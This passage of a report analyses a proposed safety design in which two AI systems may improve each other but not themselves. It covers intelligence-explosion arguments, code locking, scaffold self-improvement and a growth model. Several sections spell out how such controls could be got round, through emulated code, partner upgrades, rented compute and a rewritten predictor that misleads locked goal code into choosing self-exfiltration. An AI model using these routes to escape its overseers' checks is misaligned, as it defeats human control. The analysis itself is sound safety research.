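# Self-improving AI systems that can improve each other but not themselves: the design and what it guarantees

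## What is the proposal, and what danger is it meant to prevent?

AI systems can help people build better AI systems. A capable enough one might improve itself repeatedly, using each gain to make the next, until nobody could control it. One idea for preventing this is to divide the work between two systems, A and B, that both run on restricted hardware. Each can change the other's code and machine but not its own. The hope is that the two could still get better with each other's help, while neither could begin runaway self-improvement alone. The arrangement has no settled name, so this report calls it a "paired design".

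### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the danger in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and these would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. A survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), presents Good's passage alongside one from John von Neumann, who thought that machines which build machines have a critical size. The process degenerates below that size, but above it each machine can produce others more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive.

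The philosopher David Chalmers later turned the argument into an induction. It starts with a system AI₀ that can build a slightly more capable system, AI₁. If AI₁ can in turn build a slightly more capable AI₂, and so on, then some later system AIₙ is superintelligent. The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Without this thesis, the chain can continue forever and never reach superintelligence.

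Suppose the first round of improvement yields a gain g, and each later round yields r times the gain of the round before. If r is below 1, the total gain is finite, at g/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yampolskiy's survey gives an example of diminishing gains, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Applied to its own source code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds, for a total of roughly 24%. In "runaway improvement", r stays at or above 1 for long enough to carry a system past human control. Real systems will not keep r constant, but it still matters whether returns shrink or hold up.

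The machine that is supposed to start all this is a seed AI, which people build to begin improving its own intelligence, including its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, claimed the term in a mailing-list message (Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: AI*). He described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches either the limits of the available hardware or the intelligence it needs to create nanotechnology. In the message, Yudkowsky dismissed the fear that a seed AI would turn on humanity and treated intelligence beyond the human level as the whole point of building one.

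A seed AI is capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that its improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Plain self-improvement is weaker and quite common. A program that tunes its own settings gets better at its task, but it usually makes the easy gains early and then slows down. Yampolskiy also excludes systems that only acquire more memory of a kind they already have, because this doesn't make them better at improving themselves. Engineering a faster type of memory would count as recursive self-improvement.

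Speed is one reason to fear the process. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a warning in the 2023 Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that a burst of gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The article also reports research, based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimates that progress could speed up by a factor of two to 20. At a factor of 20, a year's worth of progress would take about eighteen days, which is faster than any regulator or safety team works. The other reason is drift, because nothing in the process guarantees that later versions will keep the goals of the first. Yampolskiy points out that a proof that a program is safe covers only that program, so somebody has to redo it after each rewrite.

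Some people have always doubted that AI systems can recursively improve themselves. Matt Mahoney listed arguments on both sides in a message to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology (Mahoney (2008), *Is there a model for RSI?*). One argument against is that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Another is that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Neither seems decisive. Algorithmic complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and a short program can be much more capable than a long one. Against the second argument, people have written chess programs that beat them, and could easily tell that the programs were better. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working example of recursive self-improvement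 was known. By May 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases, and that human review of this code had become a bottleneck.

Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* describes an easy version and a hard version. In the easy version, AI gets so good at research that it replaces human researchers and develops other, better AI. In the hard version, an AI modifies itself in some way beyond adjusting its numerical weights, and the new version runs more efficiently while keeping exactly the same memories and goals.

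This distinction matters for the paired design. Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites itself, so a rule against self-editing is an obvious safeguard to try. Good's machine designs other machines and never has to change its own code, so the rule does not seem to apply to it.

### Who may change what

For this design, self-modification means a system changing its own code, learned parameters or hardware, rather than another system's. (Yampolskiy uses the word more narrowly, for changes such as a computer virus altering its appearance without getting any better.) These need separate treatment because a present-day AI system has all three. Most of its skill lies in its learned parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Weights that do not change while the model is in use are called frozen weights. The model is surrounded by a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control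 code, which engineers can change while the weights stay frozen. In the table below, the scaffold counts as code.

| What changes | A changes A | A changes B | B changes B | B changes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | no | yes | no | yes |
| Learned parameters | no | yes | no | yes |
| Hardware, under a cap | no | no | no | no |
| Hardware, with partner upgrades | no | yes | no | yes |

The two hardware rows are alternatives, and they differ enough to need a separate discussion. The row for learned parameters is stricter than it looks, because it prevents A from learning on the job by adjusting its own weights, as a person or an animal does. A's weights stay frozen until B changes them.

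If A improves B and B does nothing in return, the arrangement is ordinary. Yudkowsky has called this non-recursive optimization, in which one component does the optimizing and another gets the benefit. The proposal is unusual because B also improves A. The two systems therefore form an improvement loop, a closed chain in which each system improves the next and the last improves the first. If no member edits itself, such a loop needs at least two members.

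The economist Robin Hanson described the general pattern in November 2008, in the post that opens the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson drew a graph in which one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and noted that the graph can contain cycles. In a graph like this, the ban on self-editing removes every arrow from a system to itself but leaves the arrows from A to B and from B to A.

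Under Yampolskiy's classification, the paired design is a kind of "indirect" recursive self-improvement, in which the improvement comes from a team of humans and an AI or of several artificial systems. In the "direct" kind, a system is responsible for all of its own modifications. Mahoney's message supports the same conclusion. In it, Mahoney asks for a model of agents that work out how to improve by themselves, and excludes agents that receive outside information on how to do it. A alone would not qualify, since its improvements come from B, but A and B treated as one agent would.

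The table has no column for a third machine, such as a successor. A successor is a new AI system that an existing one builds, and it may take over its builder's tasks. The permissions do not stop A from building one, because a successor is neither A nor B.

### Two meanings of "hardware-limited"

"Restricted hardware" could mean a hardware cap, a fixed limit on the systems' computing hardware that neither system can raise. It could also mean partner upgrades, where a system cannot alter its own machine but its partner can alter it.

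Suppose A and B start with 1,000 processors each. Under a cap, the pair stays at 2,000 processors, however they change each other's code. With partner upgrades, A may not add processors to its own machine, but it may add 1,000 to B's, and B may then do the same for A. If they can get the parts and keep doubling each other's supply, each can have more than a million processors after ten rounds without breaking a rule.

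Partner upgrades apply the ban on self-modification to machines instead of code. They add no protection that the ban does not already provide, so they do not really limit hardware. A cap is a different kind of safeguard because something outside the pair has to enforce it, which might be the people who own the building, the power supply, or the physical design of the machine. A cap can therefore fail in ways unrelated to which system edits which, for instance if one of them rents computers over the internet.

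Under Yudkowsky's 1999 definition, a seed AI runs until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to build new infrastructure. A cap that held would rule out the second outcome, but both remain possible if AI systems can upgrade each other.

In the short description of the pair, "restricted hardware" suggests a cap, while "each can change the other's machine" suggests that each system can upgrade its partner. Anyone arguing that the design is safe has to choose one of these readings.

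### The written record

Nobody has published the paired design as a specified architecture. It exists as brief statements, scattered over almost thirty years, along with a few close relatives:

- On 7 December 1998, Billy Brown suggested to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, an AI that could write and modify other programs but not re-code itself while running (Brown (1998)), to which Yudkowsky objected that two modules able to think about each other may already amount to something thinking about itself (Yudkowsky (1998), *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*).
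- In June 2008, Mahoney asked the SL4 list for a working model of recursive self-improvement, without raising the possibility of a pair.
- An undated forum post compared two AIs that can modify each other but not themselves to a pair of functions, in the programming language Lisp, that call each other.
- In 2013, participants in a forum thread discussed denying an AI the power to rewrite itself, and met the reply that it could write a new AI instead.
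- In July 2015, Alexey Turchin's map of AI safety solutions, on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), listed "restriction of the self-improvement of the AI" among its new ideas.
- In July 2026, the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) described a research system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which AI agents and the evaluators that judge them improve one another.

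The safety idea and the idea of pairing two AIs come from different people. Brown wanted a restriction that would make AI safer, but had in mind one AI and a team of human engineers. The Lisp comparison describes two AIs, each unable to modify itself, exactly as in the paired design. It was meant to point out a form of recursive self-improvement that people might overlook, which is nearly the opposite of a safety proposal. The Cambridge system is a present-day system that is only related to the paired design. Its builders wanted capable and cheap agents, and they call the work preliminary.

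Turchin's map comes closest to placing the idea among other safety measures. It extends a 2013 survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, which sorted proposals into social constraints, external constraints on an AI and internal constraints. Turchin added three more categories: using AI to create a safe AI, combining several levels of protection, and a "meta-level" of general requirements for any theory of AI safety. The paired design would span several of these categories, because the ban on self-editing is an internal constraint, a hardware cap is an external one, and the partner is an AI whose job is to keep another AI safe.

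The map also separates simple solutions, whose recipe is known today, from complex ones that still need a lot of research. Turchin's example of a simple solution is "Do not create any AI". Most simple solutions are easy to carry out but weak. Complex ones could be much stronger, but there may not be time to finish them. The paired design is complex by Turchin's test because no recipe for it exists, even though it can be stated in one sentence.

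Turchin compares restricting self-improvement to running a nuclear reactor, where operators control the intensity of a chain reaction. The accompanying text gives no particular methods and mentions only limiting self-improvement "in various ways". The comparison is good up to a point. In a reactor running at steady power, each fission leads on average to one more, and operators must keep that number, which corresponds to r in the arithmetic above, from rising. But they can measure the reaction's rate and slow it gradually with control rods that absorb neutrons. No one has a reliable way to measure r in an AI system, and the paired design has no equivalent of control rods. Its permissions only allow or forbid a change, and a permitted change may be as large as the partner can make it.

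Two other entries on the map are relevant to the paired design. One, which Turchin credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is to catch dangerous self-improvement at the start. An AI that has gone wrong might misbehave visibly as it rises from an IQ of 50 to 90, before it is clever enough to hide anything, and people could then switch it off. Turchin concedes that this would not always work, since some goals become dangerous only as their scale grows. The other entry is protection in several layers: a core of immutable rules, a human emulation that makes the high-level decisions, narrow AI tools for complex tasks, and a separate emulation that acts as a conscience and checks the ethics of each decision. The whole system's ability to improve itself would be sharply limited, so that it might have an IQ of 300 but not of a million. The conscience resembles the partner in the paired design,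 except that A can rewrite B, while Turchin gives the rest of the system no power to rewrite the conscience.

Even the longest of these statements leaves most of the design unspecified, and different ways of filling it in produce quite different machines. It leaves open whether A and B take turns or can both edit at once, and whether A keeps running while B changes it. Also unspecified are how either of them decides that a change is an improvement, whether it can undo a bad one, whether they have the same goal, and whether they can communicate other than by editing each other.

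### Why the pair might be safe

None of these papers sets out a safety case for the pair, so the one below is reconstructed from their remarks. It has three parts, which are independent enough to test one at a time. For example, a single AI that freely edited itself on a machine with capped hardware would have no partner, but the hardware limit would still apply.

The ban on self-editing is meant to prevent any system from undergoing runaway improvement on its own. A cannot rewrite itself, so its design improves only when B changes it. An operator can therefore stop A from improving by switching off B, without understanding A's code. Brown expected a single AI under a similar ban to have a "flatter enhancement trajectory" than a seed AI, meaning it would improve more slowly. The claim holds only if the ban covers every way a system could change its own abilities, not just editing its source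 files.

Another argument is that fixed hardware limits how far the systems can improve. A machine with a fixed number of processors can do only so many operations per second, and for any given task there is a best program that fits in its memory. Once the systems have found that program, further rewriting achieves nothing. Jeff Davis made this argument in a mailing-list exchange of August 1999, and Yudkowsky answered that the hardware of an early seed AI would probably be enough for intelligence beyond the human level (Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*). They disagreed about whether the bound is low enough to help, not about whether a machine of fixed size has one. If the systems can upgrade each other's hardware instead of working under a cap, the hardware is no longer fixed and the argument fails, wherever the bound lies.

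The remaining claim is that every change passes through a second system. If A picked up a harmful goal and wanted more ability to pursue it, it would have to get B to make the change, and B might refuse or notice that something was wrong. In a follow-up to the 1998 suggestion, Brown gave this role to people, who would decide on each improvement, tell the AI to write it, and then add the code themselves (Brown (1998), *RE: Singularity: AI Morality*). The paired design gives the role to another AI. This removes the delay of human review, but it also means that each AI can rewrite the code of its own reviewer.

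## What would it mean for a system to be unable to modify itself?

The ban on self-editing clearly applies when A opens the file containing its own source code and improves part of it. Most of the ways an AI system could improve don't involve editing that file. It might store a useful lesson or run a better program in its working memory, and whether the ban covers these depends on what counts as part of A. In the 2013 forum thread about denying an AI the power to rewrite itself, one participant asked the proposer to explain the word "itself", because it is hard to draw clear lines between an AI's different effects on the world.

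### Where the system ends

Changing source code, the text that programmers write, clearly counts as self-modification, but the change may not take effect immediately. In many languages, a compiler translates the source code into machine code before the program starts, so editing the source doesn't affect a program that is already running. Brown proposed an AI that "can't re-code itself while it is running". Under that wording, A could still write an improved version of its own source file, which would take effect when somebody restarted the system. Any ban on self-modification therefore has to cover both the running copy of A and the saved copy from which it will next start.

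Changing data usually does not count as self-modification, since every program changes its data. But some languages blur the difference between data and code. In Lisp, (+ 2 3) is both a list of three items and an instruction to add 2 and 3, so a program can assemble a list and then run it. A Prolog program is a collection of facts and rules, and it can add to both while it runs. Suppose a delivery planner in Prolog has a rule that vans avoid closed roads unless a night exemption applies. If the planner added a second rule that lets vans ignore closures, it would be reprogramming itself. But it could send vans down the same closed roads by adding the fact that the night exemption applies, which looks like a routine data update.

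The forum post that compared two AIs to a pair of Lisp functions also raised this problem. Systems written in languages like Lisp often keep their goals and some of their algorithms in data structures, so they might improve a great deal without changing anything a programmer would call code. The post described four logic programs. The first can rewrite its facts, the second can also add rules, the third can also delete them, and the fourth can also rewrite its logic. Do they all have the same power to improve themselves? One commenter thought the answer depends partly on how far down a system can modify itself, from source code through machine code and logic gates to the manufacturing of the chips.

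In the paired design, learned parameters count as part of the system by definition. But ordinary machine learning consists of changing parameters, and one graduate student complained in another forum discussion that current algorithms therefore modify themselves all the time. A model can now also change its parameters deliberately. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python session in which to edit the weights. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

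The model that did the editing never changed during a session, although this sounds like plain self-modification. It edited a second set of weights, which it could run and test, and which replaced the model in use only after it submitted them. Each session began from the original weights, so gains did not build up across sessions. In another task, Fan and colleagues filled eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with noise, and the undamaged model repaired the copy. They call this a model repairing itself, but it could equally be described as A editing B, which the paired design permits. If A and B start as copies of one model, the ban on self-modification forbids very little, because A can work out an improvement to their identical weights and write it into B, which can then write it into A.

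Memory is the layer where it is hardest to say what counts as self-modification. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent that fails a task, for instance because it used the wrong date format. A second agent works out the cause and writes a short lesson, which the system stores and adds to the model's input when a similar task comes up. The framework writes the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in situation *s* as π_θ(a | s, m, L), where θ is the weights, *m* the memory and L the lesson. Changing L changes the behaviour while θ stays the same. Few people would call one lesson about dates self-modification, but ten thousand lessons about how to solve problems might add up to a much more capable system. In *MemCodex* (2026), an agent goes further and programs the architecture of its own memory, so the memory is itself code.

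Recent research mostly counts changes to an agent's scaffold as self-modification. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses "self-modification" for rewriting the prompts or code that an agent runs on while leaving its weights unchanged. This matters because, as *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains, any update to an agent's scaffold also changes the agent that will produce the next update.

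A's own hardware also counts as part of the system. It is less clear whether a second computer that A rents or a tool that A builds does. People cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, but they invented calculators. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page in an online reference work associated with Yudkowsky, warns that an AI unable to edit itself might do something similar. The wider the gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think, the more reason it has to build a substitute.

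An operator could draw the boundary in at least three places:

| A changes its own | Narrow ban | Ban as defined for the pair | Wide ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, weights or hardware | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Scaffold | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Goals and rules stored as data | allowed | unclear | forbidden |
| Stored facts and lessons | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

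The narrow ban leaves A several ways to improve without B. The wide ban removes them, but then A cannot remember anything from one task to the next unless B writes it down.

### A better program inside a fixed one

Even a system that obeys a strict ban on changing its code may be able to run another program inside itself. A person can do this with pencil and paper, following the steps of any algorithm by hand, though very slowly. A commenter on the Lisp post suggested measuring how slowly. The emulation penalty of a program *p* is

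penalty(*p*) = (time the AI's fastest emulation of *p* takes) ÷ (time *p* takes when run directly on the same machine).

The commenter then took the largest penalty over all possible programs. An AI that can write and execute machine-level code has a maximum penalty of 1, so the ban puts it at no disadvantage. For an AI that can write and run a higher-level language, the commenter guessed a maximum of 10 to 100. For an AI that can compute only by using an external paper tape, the maximum is in the billions or more.

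Suppose A has a built-in routine that sorts n records in about n² steps, and the ban prevents A from replacing it. A better method takes about n log₂ n steps. A can write this method into its memory as a list of instructions and emulate them, which takes 50 times as many steps as running them directly. With 100 records, the built-in routine needs 10,000 steps and the emulated one about 33,000, so emulation is slower. At roughly 440 records, they need the same number of steps. With a million records, the built-in routine needs a trillion steps and the emulated one about a billion. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, A now finishes in one second instead of almost 17 minutes, without any change to its original code.

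A better algorithm slowed by a constant factor still wins on large enough inputs, but those inputs can be too large to be practical. If the factor is a billion, the two methods would break even at about 35 billion records, where either would take far too long. So a ban on self-editing constrains A somewhat if emulation is very slow, but hardly at all if A can run code.

The maximum penalty is more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. If it is low, A can run every program with little slowdown, including any better AI that fits on the machine. If it is high, at least one program runs slowly, but the programs that would make A more capable might still run fast. Operators can try to slow down those particular programs. The Python session that Fan and colleagues provided had no graphics processor and blocked any code that loaded a model, started another process or used the network.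 They did this to control their experiment, but similar rules would make it hard for A to run a different AI inside its own workspace.

### Locking the code

Once an operator has decided what belongs to A, they can lock it using ordinary computer engineering. Read-only memory holds code that no running program can overwrite. Processors also have privilege levels, often called rings, with the core of the operating system in ring 0 and ordinary applications in ring 3. When a ring 3 program tries to write to memory reserved for ring 0, the processor blocks the write and passes control to the operating system. Many systems can also stop a program from executing memory it can write to. A could then no longer run newly written machine code at full speed, but it could still interpret instructions one at a time, as in the sorting example.

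Rings came up in a forum argument about whether programmers could "hardwire" a safety property into an AI. Yudkowsky complained that people who say "hardwire" imagine an instruction with extra force, when no line of code has more force than another. A commenter cited rings as proof that some code is harder to modify. Yudkowsky then asked which ring would contain the part of the AI that chooses what to say to the user. The commenter admitted that this part would include nearly all of the AI, which nobody has built yet.

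Yudkowsky's main objection applies even if the lock works perfectly. Suppose the AI's goals are in ring 0, as a function U that scores outcomes, and the code that predicts outcomes is in ring 3, where the AI can change it. The AI picks the action *a* with the highest value of U(w(a)), where w(a) is the predicted outcome of *a*. Then someone, or the AI itself, rewrites the prediction code around a different scoring function, Q. The new code works out which action is best by Q, then reports to ring 0 that this action will have an outcome U scores highly and that all the others will have bad or neutral ones.

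Suppose an AI must choose between repairing a cooling pump and copying itself to an outside server. U gives a working pump 10 points and an escaped copy −100. Q ranks copying first. The rewritten predictor therefore predicts that copying will fix the pump and that repairing it will flood the building. The locked code compares the two predictions and chooses to copy. The code in ring 0 is intact and ran correctly, but the machine now pursues Q.

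Other participants looked for repairs. One suggested that the goal code could feed the predictor test cases with known answers and sharply lower the score if it failed any, but conceded that a careful rewrite would leave those answers correct and falsify the rest. Another wanted ring 0 to contain only a "small, stupid, reliable subroutine" that blocks dangerous self-changes, but nobody could answer when Yudkowsky asked what was in it. A more modest defence was that the lock, like a lid over a dangerous button, makes accidents rarer as long as lifting the lid and pressing the button are separate mistakes. That seems right for accidents, but the lock gives much less protection against a system that is searching for a way through, since the same search can find both steps.

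A fuse is more dependable than software that monitors a current, because no software bug can stop it from blowing. But an engineer can fully specify a fuse's limit with one number, such as ten amps. Physical locks therefore suit a hardware cap better than a ban on self-editing, because an instruction such as "do not turn into a system with other goals" is not a complete specification.

None of these people had a pair of systems in mind, and a pair is harder to lock. A's code cannot be in read-only memory, because B has to be able to change it. B can also change A's machine. If that machine stores A's permissions, B can end the ban on self-modification by granting A the right to edit itself. The permissions would have to be stored somewhere that neither system can write to.

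### Keeping self-changes out of the decisions

The proposer in the 2013 thread tried to avoid the problem by restricting what the AI can decide, rather than what it can write. The imagined AI has a thinking routine that answers questions, a database of beliefs, and a decision routine that picks one option from a list. "The AI can't modify itself" then means that no option on the list involves changing the AI's code, or changing its beliefs in unapproved ways. The thinking routine might still write code and store it in the database, but the decision routine could never choose to install it.

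Other participants replied that this only moves the problem elsewhere. An AI that never alters itself still alters the world, and might indirectly bring about a different version of itself, or write a new AI and hand over its tasks. To keep such options off the list, something has to predict which of them will lead to a changed AI. Ordering a faster computer or asking an engineer for advice might lead to one. In this design the thinking routine would presumably make those predictions, so the filter has the same weakness as the locked goals in ring 0.

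The proposer's answer to the hand-over problem was that an AI with a fixed decision routine could invent a new way of thinking but could not start to trust it without sufficient justification. Someone objected that an AI would be much less intelligent if it could not learn to trust a method with a good record. The proposer then allowed the AI to delegate to a sub-AI as long as it kept checking the results and could not turn the checks off. But checking the work of a smarter system is just as hard for an AI as for a person. By this point the proposer admitted that the idea was beginning to feel like "a pipe dream".

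The proposer reasonably wanted to start with a safe, inflexible system and add flexibility gradually, because people can understand such a system more easily than a flexible, unsafe one. The replies show that even a little added flexibility is enough to lose the guarantee.

### Would a system like that be useful?

Brown and Yudkowsky argued about the drawbacks of such restrictions in December 1998. They agreed at the outset that no group of humans could impose lasting artificial constraints on a self-modifying system as complex as a seed AI. In a message that Hanson quoted two days later, Brown predicted that any fixed morality module in such a system would eventually "break or be circumvented", and that a changeable one would mutate unpredictably.

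Brown concluded that people should not build a seed AI, at least not at first, and proposed using Yudkowsky's design with parts left out. The AI would have a single goal and stop running once it had achieved it. Its modules would communicate, but none would be for "thinking about thought". Finally, the AI would not be allowed to re-code itself. Brown expected that people could build such an AI much sooner than a sentient machine, and that it would be a powerful tool for solving many kinds of problems, including writing better AIs. Brown thought it might even speed up human enhancement enough to prevent an AI takeover.

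Yudkowsky replied within hours that these features were "too central to useful intelligence to be eliminated". He argued that an AI with one goal would still have to break problems into parts, and that a fairly small search could start producing its own intermediate goals. He thought self-awareness was just as hard to leave out. A chess player who wins after moving a rook can credit the move or the thinking that chose it, and so can a program that learns from results. He worried more that programmers would code self-awareness without realizing it than that it would emerge spontaneously.

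Yudkowsky's main example was EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that worked with rules of thumb and learned which of them were useful. He thought it came closer than any other existing program to the broad helper that Brown wanted, but that without its ability to watch and improve itself, it "would collapse in a heap". He took the ban on re-coding to mean that the AI would redesign pieces of itself without knowing what they were, while humans installed the results. He asked how an AI with no view of itself could document the changes well enough for those humans to understand them.

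Brown answered the next day that the dispute was about the order in which to build things. Developers could begin with something like the wizards in Microsoft Access, then build a coding module good enough to sell, and use the income to pay for research. Only after several major revisions would the program be good enough to consider turning into a seed AI, and even then people would stay in charge of each improvement. Brown did not think this could last, because the developers would sooner or later create a sentient version by accident, but they might gain a decade or so first.

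By August 1999, Yudkowsky had strengthened the objection. In his message, he called it "a design fact" that nobody can control a self-modifying AI or make a non-self-modifying one work, because the latter would be "dumb as a brick". He argued that evolution spent millions of years tuning the parts of the human mind to work together, and that an AI, which has no such history, could replace that process only through self-enhancement, with each improvement helping to produce the next.

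Today's models contradict the claim as stated, because they can do useful work without changing their weights. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave 55 real bug reports from public software projects to coding agents running on two of Anthropic's models with frozen weights. The stronger model produced code that passed every required test for 71–75% of the bugs, though this set may be somewhat easier than the full benchmark.

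Yudkowsky was right that something has to do the work of evolution, and in current systems that is training. A fixed procedure, which people write and run, adjusts billions of parameters before anyone uses the model, so the optimization comes from outside. Whether this counts as self-improvement again depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A commenter on the Arbital page grants that a network in training is in some sense "improving itself", but says the algorithm doesn't change so much that people stop understanding it. This suggests that the ban could instead depend on whether people still understand the system after a change, regardless of which system made the change.

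Arbital treats a powerful AI that does not improve itself as a real possibility. It would run algorithms that people understand, perhaps on a very large cluster of computers, under continuous monitoring. The page leaves open whether it could keep up with self-improving rivals. Another commenter there saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design, and thought that operators have already lost control once an AI builds things they do not want. This is the more damaging criticism of the paired design, which allows AI systems to do AI design and only forbids each one from modifying itself.

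### Frozen weights and a changing scaffold

A's weights are frozen between B's edits. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an agent with frozen weights can still improve a lot if it can rewrite its own scaffold.

They start with an agent that revises a piece of work in rounds. Let V be the quality of the current draft, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η_t be the gain in round t. The gains can never add up to more than the room that is left:

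η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(first draft).

If the first draft scores 0.4, the later gains total at most 0.6, so the agent can improve by 0.01 or more per round for at most 60 rounds. If the agent's tools limit it to a score of 0.7, the gains total at most 0.3. Gains must shrink towards zero while the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. If that set grows, the limit can rise and the gains may increase again.

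A new tool can expand what an agent is able to do without changing its weights. Suppose an agent is stuck because one test passes and fails at random, so it can't tell whether its repairs work. It writes a small script that runs the test in isolation, and keeps the script. From then on, it can verify repairs that it couldn't check before.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set, and that each set of weights W has a best achievable quality, V*(W), across all scaffolds. Under these assumptions, freezing the model guarantees a ceiling on quality, but gains need not shrink steadily on the way to it. Nobody has measured V*(W) for any model, so an operator who relies on the ceiling doesn't know how high it is. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after further training, and an agent that rewrites its scaffold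 between assessments would not trigger one.

Their data cannot confirm this. In the bug-fixing experiment, the stronger model's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over successive rounds. But the agents stopped working on each bug once they had fixed it, which left fewer and harder bugs for the later rounds. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also tended to fall from one saved version to the next, but it fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. A decisive experiment, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe but have not run, would keep one model fixed and give it progressively better scaffolds, ending with one in which it can write tools and keep them. If the model solved no additional tasks with the better scaffolds, their hypothesis would be wrong.

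On their account, the ceiling V*(W) limits an agent only until something changes its weights or architecture, and the paired design lets B make such changes to A. They also prove that choosing the best answer from several agents never beats the best agent's ceiling, but B can do more than choose between answers.

Between B's edits, the operator still has to decide which tools A may keep. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that they have no principled test for when an agent has expanded its reach. For example, writing a new test for a program is ordinary reasoning about the program, but running the test works like acquiring a tool. An operator could avoid this decision by letting A build anything during a task and erasing it all at the end, so that only B can make a change permanent. That rule would be easy to state and fairly easy to enforce, but it would not limit how much A's abilities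 could grow during a task that ran for months.

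## Can two systems that improve each other still run away?

Even if the ban works perfectly and neither A nor B ever changes its own code, weights or hardware, each can still change the other. The forum post that compared such a pair to two Lisp functions explains why that may be enough for runaway improvement.

### Two functions that call each other

The post defines a function f that only passes its input to another function, g, which only passes it back to f. Together the two functions are recursive, but a programmer who checked them separately would not call either one recursive, because neither calls itself. When the author ran f with the input 0, f and g called each other until Lisp ran out of memory to track the unfinished calls and stopped with an error.

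The author then imagined two AIs, neither of which can modify itself or wants to. The first adjusts the second's code to make it better at a task the first wants done. The second does the same to the first, for a different task. If they keep doing this, both may improve much as a self-improving AI would, although neither planned it.

The Lisp author's example weakens one reason for doubting that AI systems would run away. Classic arguments for AI risk assume that a capable AI with goals will naturally try to improve itself, and *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* objects that the incentives are more complicated. But each AI in the example wants only a better tool. The paired design doesn't need the AIs to want anything of the kind, because its operators build the two systems to improve each other.

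But the example shows only that a loop can exist where nothing refers to itself. It doesn't show that anything grows, because the functions pass the same 0 back and forth until the program crashes. Growth requires each AI to become better at improving the other. If A makes B better at forecasting the weather, and B makes A better at translating, neither gets better at rewriting AI systems. Yampolskiy lists the more general worry that the abilities people want to amplify may not go together with the ability to design better software. Chalmers called this the correlation obstacle. It is probably a small obstacle for two systems whose job is to rewrite AI systems.

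### A model of the pair

Nobody seems to have published a mathematical model of the paired design, so the one below is this report's own illustration. It gives each system a level, a single number for how good it is at everything, including improving its partner. The speed at which A's level rises depends on B's level, and the speed at which B's level rises depends on A's:

dA/dt = g·Bᵝ

dB/dt = g·Aᵝ

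Here g sets the overall pace, and β describes how much the improver's level matters. If β is 1, an improver that is twice as good works twice as fast. If β is 2, it works four times as fast, and if β is ½, only about 1.4 times as fast.

The model represents the ban by leaving A's own level out of the equation for A. But if A and B start at the same level, they stay equal, because they grow at the same rate. Substituting A for B in the first equation then gives dA/dt = g·Aᵝ, which describes a single system that improves itself. An evenly matched pair therefore grows as fast as the self-improving AI that the ban is supposed to rule out.

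How fast that is depends on β. With g at 0.1 and a starting level of 1:

- If β is ½, the level reaches 12 after 50 units of time. It never stops rising, but the first doubling takes about 8 units, the second 12 and the third 17.
- If β is 1, growth is exponential. The level doubles every 7 units and reaches 148 after 50.
- If β is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the level becomes infinite after 10 units. Nothing real can do this, so a real system would run into some limit that the model leaves out.

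LessWrong's page *Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Yudkowsky's view that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". He thought a gradual rise would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In the model, the dividing line is β = 1, below which each doubling takes longer than the last and above which each takes less time. But the line is less sharp than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. With β at 0.9, the level still reaches 58 after 50 units and more than 1,000 after 100. No value of β stops growth, so a ceiling has to come from something else, such as fixed hardware.

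The systems need not start out equal. Suppose β is 1, A starts at level 1 and B starts at level 3. The stronger system improves the weaker one faster than the weaker one improves it, so the gap closes. After 10 units, A is at 5.1 and B is at 5.8, so an operator who chose a simple partner for safety would not have one for long.

They may also differ in how readily they improve each other. Keep β at 1, but let B improve A at rate a and let A improve B at rate b, so that dA/dt = aB and dB/dt = bA. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

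d²A/dt² = a·dB/dt = ab·A,

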